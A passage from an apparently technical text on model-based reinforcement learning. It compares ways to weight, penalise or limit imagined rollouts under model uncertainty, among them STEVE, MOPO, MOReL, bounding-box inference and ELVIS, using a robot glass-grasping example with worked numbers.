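| Move beside the glass | 0 | 0.2 |
| Grab fast | 1 | 2.0 |

Three of the models predict that the grab lifts the glass, with a reward of 1, and one predicts that it topples the glass, with a reward of −1. The rollout happens to follow one of the three. The robot could also grasp the glass slowly, which takes five actions with a score of 0.2 each and earns the same reward at the end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fast grab has a predicted return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the slow grasp has one of $0.9^4 = 0.66$, so an agent that trusts its model prefers the fast grab.

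**Give the target less weight.** Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, introduced STEVE, which averages value-expansion targets of different lengths. It trains several models, reward functions and value networks, and each combination gives its own version of every target. The weight of the target $T_i$ with $i$ imagined steps is

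$$w_i=\frac{1/\operatorname{Var}(T_i)}{\sum_j 1/\operatorname{Var}(T_j)}$$

The table applies this to a real transition, with a reward of 0, that ends where the rollout starts.

| Imagined steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean target | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Variance | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Weight | 14% | 28% | 56% | 1% |

The final target is 0.47. The fast grab hardly affects it, but the agent still benefits from the two reliable steps before the grab.

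STEVE matched or beat both DDPG and fixed-length value expansion on every continuous control task Buckman and colleagues tried, with four runs per task. When they kept the ensembles but weighted all targets equally, the agent learned fast at first and then fell behind DDPG. The weighting therefore seems to matter more than the extra networks, though this test had only two runs per version. The weighting's main weakness is that it relies on variance, which doesn't measure bias, and the researchers found no reliable way to estimate bias. If all four models wrongly predicted a successful grab, the longest target would have almost no variance and would get nearly all the weight.

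**Subtract a penalty from the reward.** Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy on a fixed dataset with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Their $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods of this type typically use ensemble disagreement instead.

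**The agent can end the episode with a bad outcome.** *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) adds an artificial state called HALT to the model. An action with an uncertain outcome leads to HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every step. In the practical version, an outcome counts as uncertain if the largest difference between any two ensemble members' predictions exceeds a threshold (*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

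*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout in the same way but gives a reward of 0 afterwards. The table compares the returns under each rule, with $\lambda=0.5$, a threshold of 1 cm and $\kappa=1$.

| Rule | Fast grab | Slow grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Subtract a penalty (MOPO) | −0.14 | 0.25 |
| End in HALT (MOReL) | −6.48 | 0.66 |
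| End with reward 0 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Both MOPO and MOReL make the agent prefer the slow grasp. Ending the episode without a penalty would not, because the agent has already collected the doubtful reward. In a task where the agent loses a point at every step, ending the episode this way could even attract it to uncertain places.

Under MOReL, a small change in score can greatly change the return if it crosses the threshold. If the grab's score rose from 0.9 to 1.1, its return would drop from 0.81 to −6.48 under MOReL, but only from 0.31 to 0.22 under MOPO. Yu and colleagues point out that a gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

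MOPO had the highest average score on 6 of 12 standard datasets. It beat MBPO, the same kind of agent without the penalty, on 11 of them. The exception was a hopping task with partly expert data, where MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56 and imitating the data scored 112. MOPO also learned behaviour that the data did not contain. It learned to jump while running from recordings of a simulated robot that was only running. Its return was 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and the 1,809 that the best recorded episode would have earned. Kidambi and colleagues report that MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, compared with 5 for the best earlier method.

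**Replan sooner.** Planning again after every action takes a lot of computation. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Acting upon Imagination*, let the agent continue with its current plan until a check fails. They compare four checks:

- The latest prediction error is no larger than a set percentile of the errors that usually occur just after planning.
- The real state lies within $c$ predicted standard deviations of the predicted state.
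- The model reruns the remaining actions from the real state, and the predicted states stay close to the original plan.
- The model does the same rerun, and the predicted rewards stay close to the original plan.

For the last two, the agent replans when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old predictions exceeds a limit $\beta$.

The checks reduced computation by 20% to 80%, depending on the task. While learning to balance a pole on a cart, the agent with the reward check made about 28 plans per episode instead of 200, with little loss of reward. Checking rewards usually saved more computation than checking states, but on a reaching task the agent replanned at 48% of steps with the reward check and only 14% with the state check. The evidence is thin because there were only three training runs per task, and the tests with pretrained models report the best of ten runs instead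 of the average.

None of these checks would stop the fast grab, because the first two actions turn out as predicted. The robot keeps to its plan and detects the error only when it grabs.

**Keep away from uncertain states.** Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues described earlier, changes the real action before the robot takes it. Its filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposal $\pi(s)$ that satisfies a limit:

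$$a^*=\arg\min_a\lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top a\geq b$$

If the policy proposes a grab at speed 0.9 and the limit is 0.4, the robot grabs at 0.4. A second policy sets $w$ and $b$ for each state. It trains inside the model and receives a reward of 1 for each step that is safe and certain. Any other step ends the rollout with a reward of $-1/(1-\gamma_F)$, where $\gamma_F$ is the filter's own discount factor, so the penalty is 100 when $\gamma_F=0.99$. The filter therefore learns to act early, for example by slowing the hand before it reaches the glass. On the cart-pole task, Eisele and colleagues recorded at most one failure in each of ten training runs.

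### Does the error affect the value?

Most of these rules measure doubt about the predicted state, but a wrong state does not always lead to a wrong decision. Yu and colleagues state the connection exactly. For a model that predicts rewards correctly, each imagined step adds to the gap between predicted and real return in proportion to

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(\hat s')]-\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(s')]$$

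Here $\hat s'$ is the model's predicted next state, $s'$ is the real one, and $V^\pi$ is the policy's value in the environment. If the model misplaces a reflection on the glass, both states have the same value, so $G$ is zero.

The agent can't compute $G$ because it doesn't know $V^\pi$, so MOPO's theory replaces $G$ with an upper bound based on state error. With a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound requires a $\lambda$ of 9. A total variation error of 0.1 then reduces the reward by 0.9, almost the full reward for a successful grasp. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by hand.

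Talvitie and colleagues tested the difference between state error and value error in the Go-Right corridor. The unpredictable third light, which determines whether the agent wins the prize, flickers throughout the walk, but in most positions its brightness hardly affects the value of any action. An agent that weighted its targets by predicted state variance, as Abbas and colleagues had done, therefore distrusted nearly every rollout. At its best setting, it learned no faster than Q-learning. The weighting prevented the harm caused by using the model unweighted, but it also removed the benefit of planning.

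Talvitie and colleagues then measured doubt about the target itself. They gave the agent a model that generates random outcomes, ran 10 or 40 rollouts from each real transition, and used the variance of the resulting targets as the measure. This worked better because the flickering light no longer added doubt where it had no effect on value. Using 40 rollouts worked better than using 10.

The variance of the target can be small even when the model is badly wrong. The model gives each prize lamp a one-in-three chance of lighting up, independently of the others, but in reality they all light up together when the agent wins. With two lamps, the model's probability of a win is 1/9. If a win adds $X$ to the target, the variance is about $0.1X^2$. Talvitie and colleagues then built a version with ten lamps and the same underlying task. The model's probability of a win fell to 1 in 59,049, and the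 variance fell to about $0.00002X^2$. The model now underestimated the chance of winning even more, but the lower variance gave the agent less reason to doubt it. With both 10 and 40 rollouts, the agent did worse than Q-learning.

The range of the targets (the largest minus the smallest) doesn't depend on how probable the outcomes are, but the agent has to sample the extremes to measure it correctly. Forty visits to the prize location include at least one imagined win 99% of the time in the two-lamp corridor, but less than 0.1% of the time with ten lamps. In the ten-lamp corridor, the agent did better when it used the range with 40 rollouts, but still did worse than Q-learning.

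### Bounding-box inference

Talvitie and colleagues' solution is to calculate the range without sampling. In bounding-box inference, the agent describes an uncertain state by a minimum and a maximum for each variable, which together form a box. One imagined step works as follows:

1. The agent finds the highest and lowest value of each action over all states in the box.
2. It keeps every action that could be the best somewhere in the box. These are the actions whose highest value is at least as large as the best of the lowest values.
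3. The model takes the box and these actions, and returns bounds on the reward and on each variable of the next state.

The first box contains only the real next state. After the rollout, the upper bound on the $h$-step target is

$$\overline\rho_h=r_{t+1}+\sum_{i=2}^{h}\gamma^{i-1}\,\overline r_{t+i}+\gamma^h\,\overline v_{t+h}$$

where $\overline r$ is the highest possible reward and $\overline v$ the highest possible value of the last box. The lower bound $\underline\rho_h$ uses the lowest ones. The uncertainty is $u_h=\overline\rho_h-\underline\rho_h$, and the target's weight is proportional to $e^{-u_h/\tau}$.

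Suppose an imagined step takes the agent to the prize location, where the value is 20 if all lamps are on and 5 if they are off. Each lamp could be anywhere from off to fully on, so the box contains both cases. For a two-step target, the difference in value alone gives a range of $0.9^2\times15=12.15$, whether there are two lamps or ten. In the middle of the corridor, the box also covers every brightness of the flickering light, but the range is zero if the value is the same for all of them.

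With hand-written models, the method worked about as well as the sampled range in the two-lamp corridor, and adding lamps did not change its performance. Talvitie and colleagues also checked whether the method simply made the agent overrate walking right. They lowered the discount factor until the prize was no longer worth the walk, and the agent correctly learned to stay away.

The results with learned models were less clear. With regression trees, which split the inputs into regions and predict one number for each, target variance did slightly better in the two-lamp corridor. In the ten-lamp corridor, both sampling methods failed, while bounding-box inference still beat Q-learning. With neural networks, bounding-box inference beat Q-learning in both corridors, but by less in the ten-lamp corridor. Each layer of a network computes its bounds from the previous layer's, so the bounds can become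 much wider than the real range of outcomes. The sampling methods did better than expected because the networks' particular errors made the targets vary more.

On Acrobot, the two-link pendulum, agents that used the simple state-based signal learned fastest with regression trees, an unexplained result. A second version of the task added an irrelevant random number to the state. On this version, with neural networks, agents that used a range learned faster than those that used a variance. Bounding-box inference never caused the failures that unweighted planning did.

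A range has its own drawback when outcomes really are random. If a push topples the glass once in a million attempts, the range is as wide as if the glass fell half the time. The bounds can also be too narrow where the agent has little experience, because the method learns them from data. Talvitie and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Need and reliability

Kalweit and Boedecker's agent uses imagined data when it is uncertain about its action values. According to Buckman and colleagues, it measures this uncertainty by the variance among several value networks and uses more real data as the variance falls. It adjusts the overall mix of real and imagined data rather than judging each transition separately.

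This rule measures the need for data, while a prediction error measures the reliability of the data. The two call for different responses:

| | Reliable model | Unreliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain value | Train on imagined data | Collect real data |
| Well-known value | Little to gain | Ignore the model |

A simple way to combine need and error is to scale the need $n$ to between 0 and 1, like the scaled error $\tilde e$, and accept an imagined transition with probability $n(1-\tilde e)$. A high value of $n\tilde e$ could then indicate where real data would help most.

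| Situation | Need $n$ | Scaled error $\tilde e$ | Admit imagined data | Priority for real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through empty air | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Slow approach | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Fast grab | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The agent rarely imagines empty air or fast grabs, but only fast grabs are worth trying for real. The last column is misleading if the error comes from noise or an inadequate model, since more data would then change little.

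STEVE combines need and reliability by measuring both as variances of a target. In the earlier example, the target with no imagined steps had a variance of 0.04 and a weight of 14%. If the value networks agreed more closely and the variance fell to 0.0004, the weight would rise to 94%, and the agent would hardly use the model, even though it was no worse than before. Buckman and colleagues saw signs of both effects. STEVE stopped using the model almost immediately on Humanoid, their most complex task, and gradually on Swimmer, the simplest, as the value estimates improved.

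### Using value disagreement to limit imagination

ELVIS also measures disagreement among value networks, but responds in the opposite way to Kalweit and Boedecker's agent. Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, designed it to plan 15 steps ahead from camera images. For each imagined state, it computes the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of the networks' estimates, and sets

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{\max}-(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\min})\,\operatorname{norm}(\mu_t+\beta\sigma_t)$$

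where norm scales the sum to between 0 and 1. (This $\lambda_t$ is unrelated to MOPO's penalty weight.) The return from each step is then

$$G_t=\hat r_t+\gamma\left[(1-\lambda_t)\,\mu_{t+1}+\lambda_t\,G_{t+1}\right]$$

A small $\lambda_t$ replaces most of the later imagined return with the average value estimate. Suppose the current reward is 0, the predicted return from the rest of the rollout is 1, and the networks' average estimate for the next state is 0.4. With $\gamma=0.9$, $G_t$ is 0.85 for $\lambda_t=0.9$ and 0.47 for $\lambda_t=0.2$. ELVIS uses this return both to train its policy and to choose between plans.

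Disagreement among value networks can mean that the networks need more training, which favours using the model more, or that the rollout has reached an unfamiliar state, which favours using it less. The agent can't distinguish these cases from value disagreement alone. Where the networks disagree most, ELVIS falls back on their average.

The formula depends on the mean value as well as the disagreement. With $\beta=1$, a state with a mean value of 0.9 and a disagreement of 0.1 gets the same $\lambda_t$ as one with a mean of 0.2 and a disagreement of 0.8. ELVIS therefore uses less of the rollout beyond a state that all the networks rate highly. Du and colleagues intend this because they see less reason to rely on deeper imagination once a rollout has reached a promising state.

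ELVIS came first or second on each of 14 simulated control tasks against the leading agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Its average score dropped sharply when the researchers removed the uncertainty-based $\lambda_t$. They did not test a version that used only the disagreement or only the mean, so the source of the gain is unclear.

They also trained the agents in simulation to spray sand evenly onto a surface, then ran them on a real robot arm while dust hid parts of the scene. Over five trials each, the surface roughness was 2.2 mm for ELVIS, 9.3 mm for DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm for TD-MPC2. ELVIS also plans differently from both and, unlike TD-MPC2, has a memory, so the gap on the real robot can't be attributed to $\lambda_t$ alone.

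### The cost of caution

An agent that rejects imagined data about fast grabs has to learn about them from real attempts. If its policy never tries a fast grab, the model doesn't improve there and the gate keeps rejecting its predictions. A penalty can make this worse because, as in MOPO and MOReL, it trains the policy to avoid fast grabs instead of just leaving it untrained on them. STEVE interferes least because it falls back on targets with fewer imagined steps.

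Kidambi and colleagues' theory shows how large the loss can be. Let $T$ be the number of steps before the best possible policy first takes an action whose outcome the agent classes as uncertain. Even with a very large dataset and perfect planning, the bound on the lost return still contains the term

$$\frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and a largest reward of 1, this term is about 7 if the best policy reaches unknown territory after 10 steps, and about 0.1 if it does so after 50. More recordings of the same behaviour don't remove the term, because they contain no data from the unknown territory.

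An agent with a fixed dataset may be unable to avoid this loss. But Yu and colleagues note that if an agent can still collect data, errors in unfamiliar states can drive exploration and lead to corrections. Such an agent can explore while remaining cautious about imagined data. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation* (2021) describes an agent that chooses actions based on both expected return and the novelty of what it will observe, and gives uncertain imagined transitions less weight in training.

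An agent that seeks out doubtful predictions may break the glass when an attempt fails. To avoid such damage, Dyna-SAuR explores only inside its certain set. On the cart-pole task, the set grew to include the goal, which was initially far outside it. On the walking task, which has 17 state variables, performance levelled off early, and Eisele and colleagues list slow expansion in such large spaces as a limitation. A similar agent with no safety filter earned higher returns on both tasks but failed far more often during training.
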